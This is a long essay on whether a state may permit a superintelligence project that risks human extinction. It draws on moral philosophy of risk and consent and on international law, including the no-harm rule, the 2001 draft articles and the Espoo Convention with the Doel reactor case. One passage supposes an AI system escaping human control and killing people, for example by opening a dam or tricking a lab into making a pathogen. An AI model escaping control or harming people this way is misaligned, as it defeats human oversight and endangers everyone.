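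Applying any threshold also requires an estimate of the probability of harm. Many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but many developers would give a much lower figure for their own project. According to another Jotwell review, Oberdiek argues that a developer's sincere belief cannot settle which probability to use, because that would excuse someone who ignored evidence of danger. Past frequencies don't settle it either, because a driver's chance of a fatal crash depends on whether he is counted among men, Americans or people who drive at night. Oberdiek would base the probability on the evidence, which works tolerably well for cars but is harder for superintelligence, because there is no record of earlier cases.

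### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own solution starts from a right not to face risks that other people create. He thinks other considerations can outweigh this right. In his view, you may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a wider arrangement that shares risks and benefits fairly and leaves her better off. Driving qualifies because the woman you endanger may drive too, and both of you live better with cars than without them. The exchange can also involve different things, such as a factory's fumes for a railway's noise.

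The legal philosopher Charles Fried had made a similar suggestion, that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. Nozick pointed out that some people would lose from such a bargain, such as a child who is killed by a car before ever getting to drive one.

The project in Nevada is much harder to justify this way than driving is. The shopkeeper in Lagos gets no comparable permission in return, because hardly anyone in Nigeria is able to start such a project, and the US government would be unlikely to welcome it if they could. The arrangement also isn't to her advantage, since the project raises her chance of early death by a full percentage point and the medicine lowers it by only half a point.

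The project could still pass Hansson's test if the medicine reached everyone equally. It would then cut each person's chance of early death by about 1.65 percentage points, which outweighs the 1% risk. The 7.23 billion people who lost from the original plan would now gain. On this view, much of what is wrong with the project is how its owners propose to share the medicine. They would have to correct that before starting, in a form that people abroad could enforce. A company's promise to be generous later would not be enough, particularly if the company expects to control the most powerful technology in the world by then.

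Improving someone's prospects may still not entitle you to gamble with her life. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without asking has wronged her even if the operation improved her chances. Hansson could reply that a surgeon can ask, while drivers can't ask everyone in town. A developer who puts the whole world at risk can't ask everyone either, but the stakes are like those of surgery, and it isn't obvious which comparison should carry more weight.

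The developer has rights as well. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) argues that an account of permissible risk must respect the rights of both the people who act and the people they endanger. Drivers and the people they endanger are mostly the same people, so a ban on driving would take as much from them as it protects. A ban on superintelligence would restrict a few companies to protect billions of people. Nozick thought that neighbours who stop a factory from using a dangerous process owe the owner nothing for his lost profits.

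### What nobody could reasonably reject

In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts on its own, so a billion people's headaches cannot add up to outweigh one person's death. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge the objections before or after the outcome is known.

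The strength of an objection judged beforehand, or *ex ante*, depends on how much the decision worsens that person's prospects. The shopkeeper can object that the project lowers her chance of survival by half a percentage point. A patient in a richer country can object that a ban would lower his by nine. If the strongest individual objection decides the matter, the patient wins, even though 7.23 billion people are on the shopkeeper's side, because their complaints can't be added together. Many contractualists would add that it is unreasonable to demand a benefit that depends on putting someone else in danger. That seems right, but it makes the answer depend on a judgment about fairness as well as on the figures.

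The *ex post* view judges people's objections afterwards, by what actually happened to them. It seems to forbid air travel, which will eventually kill somebody on the ground. She could object to losing her life, while each passenger could object only to a longer journey if flights were banned. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the *ex post* view but concedes that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities that most people think permissible. The view gives no clear answer on the superintelligence project. People killed by the machine would object to losing their lives, but if nobody built it, people who died of diseases it could have cured would have the same objection.

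*Ex ante and ex post contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) tries to combine the two views, counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. The philosopher Tomi Francis discusses similar cases and argues, against the most popular versions of both views, that it is sometimes right to prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people instead of certain harm to a few. A 1% chance of killing everyone is an extreme example of such a risk, and on Francis's view the number of people threatened could count against the project.

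Some contractualists would permit socially useful risks and focus on what society owes the people who are harmed. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that the *ex ante* view cannot always explain why victims deserve compensation, since on that view a person who had good prospects beforehand has no remaining complaint. This dispute has no practical importance for extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

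### Who could consent for everyone?

Real consent would avoid most of these difficulties. If everyone who faced the 1% risk had freely accepted it, few people would say that the developer had wronged them. John Locke is a partial exception because, as Nozick notes, he thought that you have no right to kill yourself and so cannot permit someone else to kill you. But even Locke's followers generally let people take dangerous jobs.

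Asking all 8.23 billion people to accept the risk would be nearly impossible, and even if 99.9% of them accepted, more than 8 million would have refused. A doctor running a drug trial can leave out people who refuse, but no developer can build a superintelligence that endangers only the volunteers. Either one refusal stops the project, or the majority exposes the minority to a risk of death without its consent. About a quarter of the people alive are also children under 15, most of whom are too young to decide.

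Another approach relies on what people would agree to under fair conditions. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both imagined people choosing the rules of society without knowing who they would be in it. Harsanyi's choosers assume an equal chance of being anyone. They would accept the project above because it gives them about a 12% chance of gaining nine points and an 88% chance of losing half a point, an average gain of around 0.65 points. Rawls's choosers try to make the worst position as good as possible. They would refuse the project unless the medicine were shared differently, because it makes things worse for people outside the richer countries, who are already worst off.

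The same method therefore supports both answers, depending on who we imagine choosing. Hansson doubts that it helps with risk at all, because people who face real dangers already know roughly who and where they are. Hypothetical agreement also differs from actual agreement. If you would have lent me your car had I asked, you probably won't be angry that I took it, but you still never gave me permission.

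Governments regularly accept risks on behalf of their citizens, for instance when they permit a chemical plant or send conscripts to war. An elected government does this even for people who voted against it. Those people can reasonably accept this partly because they may win the next election and reverse the decision, which would be impossible if the decision led to extinction. An elected government's consent is therefore a weaker justification for imposing a risk of extinction than for permitting a chemical plant, though still a much stronger one than no consent at all.

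Undemocratic governments are a bigger problem. China's government speaks for about 1.4 billion people, 17% of humanity, who have never chosen it in a competitive national election. If authority comes only from the people a body represents, it is hard to see how that government could accept a risk of death on their behalf. The legal scholar Evan Fox-Decent argues instead that a state is like a trustee or guardian, whose authority comes from its duty to the people in its care. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), people need not have chosen such a guardian, but it must act in their interests and they must be able to revoke its authority.

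An autocracy could meet the first of these conditions in a particular case, by successfully bargaining for an equal share of the medicine. It would usually fail the second, since people who cannot remove their rulers cannot revoke what those rulers agree to. A ruler might also trade his country's agreement for weapons or money that ordinary people never see.

This objection is weaker when an undemocratic government refuses than when it consents. If a guardian with doubtful authority turns down a dangerous operation, the child is at least left as she was, whereas approving it exposes her to the risk. If the Chinese government refused an American project, its refusal could be a reason to stop even for someone who would have given its approval little weight. But the refusal might be selfish, and it would harm Chinese patients if the medicine is as good as its developers say.

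Nobody can get consent from people not yet born. Parents accept risks for young children, normally for the children's own good, and one could try to justify risks to later generations in the same way, since they would inherit the medicine. But if the project kills everyone, those generations will never exist. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that only actual people can give contractualist reasons, and that people who certainly exist take priority over those who may not. If so, a person who never exists cannot complain that nobody asked her. Someone could still think that the loss of all future generations would be the worst thing about extinction, but would have to explain this by the value of what would be lost rather than by a theory of consent.

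### Does superintelligence need humanity's consent?

Rost writes that prominent researchers regard building superintelligence without "explicit humanity-wide consent" as an impermissible imposition. He cites Aguirre's essay and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. His reference list gives the wrong subtitle for Aguirre's essay, one that describes superintelligence without humanity's consent as theft. The actual subtitle is about closing the gates to superintelligence and what to build instead.

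Aguirre holds something close to the view Rost attributes to him. He writes that such a momentous and irreversible decision should be made "by humanity as a whole", and he calls it deeply wrong that nearly all of humanity has no part in the discussion. But his main argument is that nobody could control a superintelligence, no matter who had agreed to it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on consent even less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* summarizes their book as arguing that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. If they are right, the project would almost certainly kill everyone, and a unanimous vote in favour would mainly show that the voters had misunderstood it. Consent matters most when the odds of catastrophe are intermediate and a reasonable person might either accept or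 refuse the risk.

People often reply that humanity is already in danger. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, found several speakers who expect superintelligence to remove threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. On this view, banning it also exposes people to risks they never accepted. Suppose these other threats have a 3% chance of causing extinction, and a superintelligence that worked would reduce that to 1%. If the project to build it added a 1% risk of its own, the total would still fall to about 2%. If those figures were right, almost everybody would have a good reason to agree to the project.

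A surgeon who knows the odds of an operation still has to discuss them with the patient. The developers may well understand the odds of their technology better than a shopkeeper in Lagos does. But the philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that people have the authority to decide because they know more. The developers also have a financial interest in the decision, since they own shares in the project.

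Aguirre argues that the promised benefits of superintelligence can wait, because almost everyone will still get them if people build it only once it is safe, whereas a failed attempt would end everything. But roughly 60 million people die every year, and if the promised medicine is real, many people it could have saved would die during a ten-year delay. A patient with a fatal disease might reasonably accept a 1% risk that a healthy twenty-year-old would refuse. That is a strong reason to ask both of them, though they are unlikely to agree.

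Critics of humanity-wide consent can fairly object that requiring everyone to agree would therefore amount to a permanent ban. Aguirre's proposals are less demanding. He would prohibit the largest AI systems until countries agreed to lift a cap on computing power, and he leaves open going further after "a meaningful global dialogue". In practice, governments would then consent on humanity's behalf, including some that their people cannot remove.

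## What must a state do under general international law before it permits a risk to others?

No treaty on superintelligence exists, but customary international law binds every state without one. It consists of rules that are binding because states generally follow them and regard them as law. Under one of these, the no-harm rule, a state must not let activities on its territory cause serious damage in another state. Tribunals first applied the rule to damage that had already happened, and later added duties that apply before a project begins.

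### Fumes over the border

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. Canada and the United States sent the dispute to a tribunal. In 1938 it awarded $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state has the right to use its territory, or let anyone else use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The victim had to establish the injury by "clear and convincing evidence". The tribunal also required Canada to make sure that the smelter did no more damage.

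The smelter belonged to a private company, so the *Trail Smelter* decision made a state responsible for what it lets businesses do. The same reasoning would cover an AI developer in Nevada. But scientists had spent years studying the damage in that case. Farmers who feared fumes from a smelter that had not yet been built would have had no such evidence.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, stated the principle more broadly in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. It held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate the rights of other states, and that Albania should have warned the ships.

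### Consultation without a veto

Water from Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees, naturally flows into Spain. France wanted to divert it to generate electricity and promised to return the same amount to the river before the border. Spain tried to stop the project, arguing in the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) that an 1866 treaty required its agreement before work could begin.

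The tribunal ruled for France. It found that neither the treaty nor customary law required France to get Spain's agreement. Such a requirement would have given Spain a veto over what France did on its own territory. But France did have to consult Spain in good faith. Under *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)*, a state can breach that duty by breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delays or systematically refusing to consider the other side's interests. France had done none of these things.

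Lawyers still cite the *Lac Lanoux* decision to show that neighbours have no veto, but it concerned an ordinary hydroelectric scheme. The tribunal remarked that nobody had claimed the works were riskier than similar ones elsewhere, so it did not have to decide whether a neighbour could block an exceptionally dangerous project.

### A duty to find out first

In 2005 Uruguay authorized one of the world's largest pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina, over Argentina's strong objections. Argentina took the case to the International Court of Justice in 2006, and the mill had been running for more than two years when the court ruled in April 2010. The court recognized a duty under international law to assess a project's environmental impact when the project may cause significant harm across a border (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*).

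The court treated this as part of due diligence. That duty requires a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent harm, but not to guarantee that none will occur. The court left each state to decide what an assessment must contain. Uruguay had broken a treaty by failing to inform the two countries' river commission before issuing the permits. But Argentina had not proved that the mill was polluting the river, and the judges voted 11 to 3 to let the mill keep operating, according to Environmental Protection's *ICJ* (2010).

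In December 2015 the court decided two disputes about the San Juan River together. Costa Rica had complained about Nicaragua dredging the river, and Nicaragua about Costa Rica building a road along it. The court held that a state must first check whether a project risks significant harm abroad. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other state and consult it where necessary to work out how to prevent the harm.

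In *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the International Court of Justice found that Nicaragua did not have to assess its dredging because the dredging posed no risk of significant transboundary harm. Costa Rica's road did pose such a risk, and the court found that Costa Rica had violated its duty to assess it. Costa Rica had produced studies, but only of stretches of road it had already built. The road added at most 2% to the river's sediment, however, and the court found that Costa Rica had not breached its duty to prevent significant harm.

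This means that a state can break the law even if nobody is ever hurt. A government worried about a superintelligence project could therefore complain about a missing assessment without waiting for a disaster. But by skipping the assessment, Costa Rica also avoided a ruling on whether it should have notified Nicaragua. According to the American Society of International Law, the court could not determine this because there was no assessment to show how serious the risk was.

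### From neighbours to the whole world

Each of these disputes involved two states and one identifiable source of harm. Climate change has sources and victims in every country. In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate and what the legal consequences are if they fail. The court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025.

The court held that the customary duty to prevent environmental harm is "not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm", according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. The duty covers harm to the global climate, is stricter for graver risks, and requires precaution when the science is uncertain. It binds even states that have joined no climate treaty, according to Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025). States owe it to the international community as a whole, as the law firm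 Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* notes, so a government can object even if it doesn't share a border with the polluter. In practice, states must also regulate private companies, according to E-International Relations' *Climate Justice after the ICJ*.

The court was answering a question about greenhouse gases and the environment, although its words would be close to a law on superintelligence if "human survival" replaced "the climate". Its opinion is also advisory, so it is an authoritative reading of the law but does not itself bind anyone.

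### The procedure in the 2001 articles

The fullest account of what a state must do before it permits a dangerous activity is the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles predate the court's rulings on the pulp mill, the San Juan River and the climate. They are not a treaty. The General Assembly only took note of them, as their main drafter recalls in Pemmaraju (2023), *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. Some of their rules bind states anyway because they match customary law, but others probably go beyond it.

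Article 2 defines risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The Commission sets no minimum probability and considers probability and severity together. A 1% chance of killing everyone would easily qualify. One chance in a million probably would too, since it would still mean thousands of expected deaths abroad. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of eminent international lawyers, used nearly the same words as recently as August 2025 in a resolution on environmental harm outside national jurisdiction.

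Article 3 requires due diligence for activities that pose such a risk, with more care required for more dangerous activities. The articles then set out a procedure for the "state of origin", the country where the activity takes place.

**Authorization (article 6).** The state must forbid the activity unless it has given permission. If Congress repealed a ban on superintelligence and did not replace it with a licensing system, the United States would breach this article, because a developer could start without permission. A country that had never passed a ban would be in the same position, since the article also covers activities already under way. States may choose the form of permission, so a vote in Congress approving one project could be enough.

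**Risk assessment (article 7).** The state must base its decision on an assessment of possible harm to people, property and the environment in other countries. The developer can carry out the assessment, but the government must have it evaluated and take responsibility for the conclusions.

**Notification (article 8).** If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, the state must tell the countries likely to be affected and send them the technical information the assessment is based on. It must then wait up to six months for their replies before deciding.

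**Consultation (article 9).** Any of the countries involved can demand talks about how to prevent the harm. They must all make a real attempt to reach a solution acceptable to everyone involved. If the talks fail, the state of origin may still authorize the activity, but it must take the other countries' interests into account. The Commission explains that any other rule would in effect give those countries a veto.

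**An equitable balance of interests (article 10).** During the talks, the countries must weigh all relevant factors. These include the degree of risk, the means of preventing or repairing the harm, the activity's benefits to the state of origin, the cost of prevention, whether another activity could replace the proposed one, and the safety standards that the other countries apply to their own similar activities.

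Several of these factors would count against a superintelligence project. Nobody could repair an extinction, and researchers might achieve much of the promised medical progress with narrower AI systems. If the United Kingdom had banned superintelligence at home, its objection would carry more weight than that of a country whose own companies were trying to build it. But the article gives no factor a fixed weight, so the United States could reply that the benefits are enormous and the risk is small. The Commission also thought that preventive measures should not be so expensive that the activity stops being economically viable, which is a reasonable limit for a chemical plant but a strange one for a project that could kill everyone.

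### Are AI's dangers "physical consequences"?

The articles apply only to harm that activities cause "through their physical consequences" (article 1). The Commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary and social policy, such as job losses in Turkey that might follow a rise in American interest rates. Its commentary adds that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the harm must result from that quality. Stockpiling weapons qualifies if the stockpile could explode, but not merely because somebody might fire the weapons in a war.

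A strict reader could say that the article excludes the harm a superintelligence project might cause. If the project's system escaped human control and killed people by opening the gates of a dam, or by tricking a laboratory into making a pathogen, the deaths would be physical. But they would result from what the system worked out and the instructions it sent, not from the buildings, chips and large amounts of electricity the project needs.

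A looser reading compares losing control of the system to the stockpile blowing up, since both are accidents that arise from the nature of the thing. This seems closer to what the Commission wanted, because it was trying to exclude economic policy, not machines that kill people. This reading would not cover a foreign army stealing the system and using it as a weapon, which would be more like firing the stockpiled weapons than having them explode by accident.

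Article 1 restricts only the articles themselves, and the customary no-harm rule might apply more broadly. States have shown little enthusiasm for extending that rule to computers and generally treat due diligence in cyberspace as a voluntary norm, although UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* notes that some consider it binding. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, which may eventually clarify the point. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* finds no direct link between the climate opinion and cyber operations, but predicts that some states will use the court's reasoning anyway.

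Some recent legal writers would apply the existing principles to AI. The legal scholar Jon Truby argues that due diligence and the prevention of transboundary harm support joint planning for a superintelligence that escapes control, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

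Their approach avoids the problem of physical consequences, because a right to life protects people however they are killed. But it may not protect people abroad. The United States has long maintained that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects only people on its own territory, which would leave out the shopkeeper in Lagos. Druzin and his co-authors also acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires. And a duty to regulate is weaker than a duty to refuse permission, since a state could meet it by issuing a licence with strict conditions.

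Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, argues that the law needs to change because it was built to judge the acts of identifiable people and governments, whereas harm from AI can emerge from many developers, users and machines interacting. He would turn due diligence into a continuous duty to look for risks and reduce them, with compulsory assessments of high-impact AI systems. He also wants the law to recognize that some technologies need collective limits regardless of what any one state agrees to. That he proposes such limits as a reform suggests that current law still lets a state decide alone.

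### Assessing the risk

An engineer can estimate how much soil a new road will wash into a river, but there is no comparable way to calculate the chance that a superintelligence escapes control. Does that make the duty to assess the risk impossible to fulfil?

Article 7 doesn't require a single figure for the risk, so disagreement among experts probably doesn't prevent a government from assessing it. The government could describe the ways the project might fail, the evidence that its safeguards work and the range of expert estimates. The Espoo Convention, a treaty on assessing environmental effects abroad, already requires assessments to identify gaps in knowledge. But if one group of experts puts the risk at 10% and another at one in a million, an assessment can report the disagreement accurately and still leave Congress with no good way to decide.

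Under the 2001 articles, a risk exists if a properly informed observer knew or should have known of it. A developer's confidence would not settle the matter, nor would a government's ignorance, because states have a continuing duty to identify dangerous activities. States are not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen, but a legislature that once banned superintelligence as a threat to human life could hardly call the danger unforeseeable after lifting the ban. Druzin and his co-authors cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

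Under the version of the precautionary principle that most governments endorsed at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This principle supports requiring a developer to take safety measures before anyone has proved the danger. It gives much less guidance on whether a project should go ahead once the developer has taken every measure anyone can think of.

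### Notifying 192 governments

The articles allow for several affected states, but the Commission expected that most activities would involve only a few. A superintelligence project in Nevada would affect the other 192 members of the United Nations. Notifying them all is easy enough, and the Commission suggests sharing information through an international organization when many states are involved. Consulting them would be much harder, because each could demand talks, and some would want the project stopped while others would want a share of the technology.

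Other governments might also learn very little, because Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, and the design of a superintelligence would qualify on both grounds. The state must still provide as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the harm that might result. But other governments would have trouble checking an American claim that the risk was one in a million without seeing the tests behind it.

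Article 13 comes closest to giving ordinary people in other countries a say. It requires states to inform the public likely to be affected, including those abroad, and to find out what they think. Where direct contact is impractical, the information can go through their own government. This may be more than customary law requires. In the *Pulp Mills* case, the court found that none of the rules Argentina relied on obliged Uruguay to consult the people living near the mill.

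If the United States did all this and most governments still objected, they could argue that the only appropriate measure against extinction is not to build the system at all. Article 3 puts preventing harm ahead of minimizing the risk of it, and the climate opinion requires more care when more is at stake. The United States could point to article 9, which expressly lets the state of origin go ahead if talks fail. The text would better support the United States, although the Commission had factories and reactors in mind when it wrote it. No court has decided the question for a danger of this size.

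### What an injured state can claim

If these duties cover AI and the United States approved the project without an assessment or notice, it would be in breach from the day of approval. Other states could demand that it stop the breach and make amends. Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on states' legal obligations* lists ending the harmful activity and paying compensation among the possible consequences of breaching the climate duties.

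Getting a court to order any of this in time would be difficult. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. The UN Security Council can enforce the court's judgments, but the United States has a veto there. The court can issue emergency orders before its final decision, but states don't always obey them. France kept testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific after such an order in 1973.

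The court is also reluctant to halt projects while it considers a case. In 2006 it refused to stop construction of the Uruguayan mill. In 1991 it refused Finland's request to halt a Danish bridge that would have blocked the passage of tall oil rigs, but warned that Denmark might later have to modify or dismantle the bridge. That was a sensible way to protect Finland's rights, because the bridge could still be changed after the judgment. A superintelligence that had escaped human control might do harm before the court ruled, and people might be unable to make it comply with the ruling.

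Other states can take countermeasures without going to court. This means suspending some of their own obligations, such as trade commitments, to the state that broke the law. Countermeasures must be proportionate and cannot involve force. They might be more effective than a lawsuit if enough large economies acted together before the project started. A small country acting alone would probably hurt itself more than it hurt the United States.

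Washington farmers obtained compensation for the smelter's fumes, but the Commission preferred prevention because compensation often cannot restore what people had before. Even if a disaster left survivors to claim compensation, the amount owed could exceed what any state can pay. If a failed project killed 10 million people abroad and each death were valued at $1 million, the state would owe $10 trillion, roughly twice what the US federal government collects in a year.

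The victims would also have to show what caused the harm. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, identifies the opaque internal workings of machine-learning systems as a new legal difficulty. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that scholars have worked out far more about preventing harm from AI than about who should pay for it, especially when the harm crosses borders.

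For an irreversible danger, the useful duties are therefore those a state can breach while there is still time to object, such as the duties to assess and notify. So far the International Court of Justice has enforced them lightly. Uruguay failed to inform the river commission and Costa Rica failed to assess the environmental impact of its road, and in both cases the court held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy.

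## When do treaties give other countries a right to be consulted or to refuse?

Under general international law, a country must notify and consult others before it permits a risk to them, but it can go ahead even if they object. Treaties can set stricter rules. Some set out the consultation in detail, and in one European case the courts enforced such rules against a parliament. Others let a foreign government refuse consent. The results can look odd, because a country needs its neighbour's consent to send it a lorry-load of toxic waste but not to build a nuclear reactor just across the border.

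### From notification to decision

The leading treaty on consultation is the 1991 Espoo Convention, which has about 45 parties, mostly in Europe. It covers a list of large projects, including nuclear reactors, oil refineries and big dams, when they are likely to cause significant harm across a border.

Under UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, the country planning such a project must notify any country it thinks the project may affect. It must do so as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. The notice describes the project, its possible effects abroad and the kind of decision officials might make, and gives a reasonable deadline for a reply.

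If the other country wants to take part, the planning country prepares an environmental assessment and sends it to that country. According to a UNECE leaflet on the procedure, authorities and members of the public there can comment, and the two governments then hold talks. The talks can cover alternatives, including not building the project. The planning country then makes its decision and sends it to the other government with reasons.

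The treaty gives a farmer who lives across the border from a planned reactor the same opportunity to comment as people on the reactor's side. UNECE explains that the final decision must take foreign objections into account. But the licensing country can consider her objection, reject it and build the reactor.

The procedure suits permits that officials issue, but it is less clear how it applies when a legislature approves a project itself. A 2003 protocol extends the convention's principles to legislation, but governments need only try to consider environmental effects when they draft a law. Belgium's parliament provided a much better test of how the procedure applies to approval by a legislature.

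### The Belgian parliament and the Doel reactors

In 2003 Belgium passed a law to close each of its seven nuclear reactors after 40 years of operation. Doel 1, on the river Scheldt a few kilometres from the Dutch border, stopped producing electricity in February 2015. The law required Doel 2, the reactor next to it, to stop that December. By then the government was worried about electricity shortages. On 28 June 2015 parliament passed an Act that let Doel 1 restart and gave both reactors about ten more years. The operator, Electrabel, later agreed to spend about €700 million on upgrades.

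Parliament voted without an environmental assessment or a formal consultation across the border. Two Belgian environmental groups asked the country's Constitutional Court to annul the Act, and that court referred the case to the EU's highest court.

In July 2019, in case C-411/17, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the extension and the upgrades were a single project, with risks comparable to those of starting the reactors for the first time (*The Belgian law extending the operating life of nuclear power stations*, 2019). EU law therefore required a full assessment. Because the reactors were so near the border, the assessment also had to follow the EU's procedure for effects in another member state.

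All this had to happen before parliament adopted the Act. Belgium had disputed this timing because Doel 1 still needed another permit before it could restart. But the Act had already settled the project's main features, and nobody was likely to reopen them later. The same reasoning would matter for superintelligence if Congress lifted a ban by statute and left the details of each project to a department. Waiting to consult other countries until the department considered a project would be too late, because Congress would already have decided the question they cared about most.

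### Why a vote in parliament was not enough

The EU's directive on environmental assessment had an exemption that seemed to fit Belgium. The directive did not apply to projects that a legislature adopted in detail by a specific Act. The EU explained in the preamble that it assumed the legislative process would already achieve the directive's aims, including supplying information.

The EU court had read this exemption narrowly for years. The European Commission's *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a digest of the case law, sets out two conditions. The Act must approve the project precisely and finally, so that the developer needs no further permission to proceed. The legislature must also have roughly the information that an ordinary licensing authority would have, including at least a description of the project, its main environmental effects, the measures to reduce them,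 the main alternatives, and a summary that a non-specialist can follow.

In 2011 the court applied these conditions to permits that the regional parliament of Wallonia, in southern Belgium, had ratified. It held that an Act does not qualify if it merely endorses what officials have already decided. It also held that a court must be able to check whether the conditions are met and set the Act aside if they are not.

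The Doel Act failed on both counts. The Belgian Constitutional Court (2020) found that members of parliament had voted only on the principle of running the reactors for longer, not on the upgrades, and that the parliamentary record did not show that they had the minimum information. Members had read studies and heard experts on the danger of power shortages, and had learned that the extension might create another 350 cubic metres of radioactive waste. According to InforMEA's *Inter-Environnement Wallonie en Bond Beter Leefmilieu Vlaanderen* (2020), they also had a list of the necessary works and a draft plan from the operator, which the court took as proof that the effects could have been assessed in time.

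The exemption was based on the idea that a separate public consultation adds less when elected representatives have examined a project closely and debated it in public. That is reasonable, but only for the public they represent. If the Belgian parliament had examined the project thoroughly, the Dutch would have lost their rights under the directive, even though they had elected none of its members.

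The EU has since closed this gap. ClientEarth's *CJEU confirms that environmental impacts of life-time extensions must be assessed* (2019) notes that the old exemption does not cover projects begun after 16 May 2017. The new exemption lets a country skip the public consultation when its legislature adopts a project by a specific Act, but the country keeps its duties toward other member states. An emergency exemption may let a government skip the ordinary assessment when there is a probable and urgent threat to its electricity supply, but the government must still go through the cross-border procedure.

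### An unlawful Act that stayed in force

On 5 March 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the Act, but kept its effects in place until 31 December 2022 at the latest. The EU court had allowed this only if Belgium faced a genuine and serious threat to its electricity supply that it could not avert in another way, such as by importing power, and only for as long as it took to correct the breach. The Belgian court decided that imports would not be enough, partly because neighbouring countries were closing power stations too.

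The legal scholar Ilina Cenevska objects that the EU court gave national authorities no guidance on what counts as a serious threat, and that a country which passes the test gets almost complete discretion. The compromise can be defended, since a blackout can kill people and two old reactors were unlikely to have a major accident in under three years. That argument would not apply to a superintelligence project, which might cause a disaster before the consultation ended.

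Belgium held its cross-border consultation from April to June 2021, more than five years after Doel 1 had restarted. The consultation drew 9,552 responses, according to slides by the president of the Constitutional Court, Lavrysen, in *Case C-411/17, Inter-Environnement Wallonie and Bond Beter Leefmilieu Vlaanderen*. A new Act followed in October 2022. Doel 1 closed in February 2025 and Doel 2 on 30 November 2025, according to Enerdata's *Belgium permanently shuts down its 445 MW Doel 2 nuclear reactor*. These dates almost exactly match those in the annulled Act, so the lawsuit did not shorten either reactor's life.

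It did change how Belgium makes such decisions. Before extending two other reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, the government carried out an assessment and consulted across borders. The economics ministry, FPS Economy, presented these steps as complying with the 2020 judgment.

The Doel ruling also depended on institutions that most of the world lacks. The EU court relied on the directive and found no need to interpret the Espoo Convention. EU law overrides national law, and Belgium has a court that can annul acts of parliament. The UK is a party to the convention, but its courts cannot strike down an act of parliament. The United States signed the convention in 1991 but never ratified it.

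### When a government does not ask

Where no court can intervene, the convention relies on an Implementation Committee to examine complaints and report to a meeting of all the parties, but its record on nuclear power is discouraging.

The committee found that the UK had failed to notify every country that a new nuclear plant at Hinkley Point, in south-west England, might affect, according to EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017). In July 2017 the UK government told Germany that it had not breached the convention and that the parties had not endorsed the committee's recommendations. It still offered Germany a chance to comment, but it had approved the plant years earlier. The case exposed a weakness in the treaty, which requires a country to notify others only if significant harm abroad is "likely" and lets that country make the first judgment.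 A reactor accident would be severe but is improbable, so a government can conclude that it doesn't have to notify anyone.

Belarus built its first nuclear power station at Astravets, about 50 kilometres from the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius. In 2011 Lithuania complained that Belarus had not answered its questions about safety, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The construction site of the Ostrovets NPP chosen in violation*. The committee found that Belarus had chosen the site before notifying its neighbours. Charter 97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP* reports that in 2019 the parties agreed Belarus had not provided enough information to justify the choice. The plant began producing electricity in 2020. Lithuania was still protesting in March 2026, and Belarus was by then discussing a third reactor, according to the Council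 of the European Union's *Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets* (2026).

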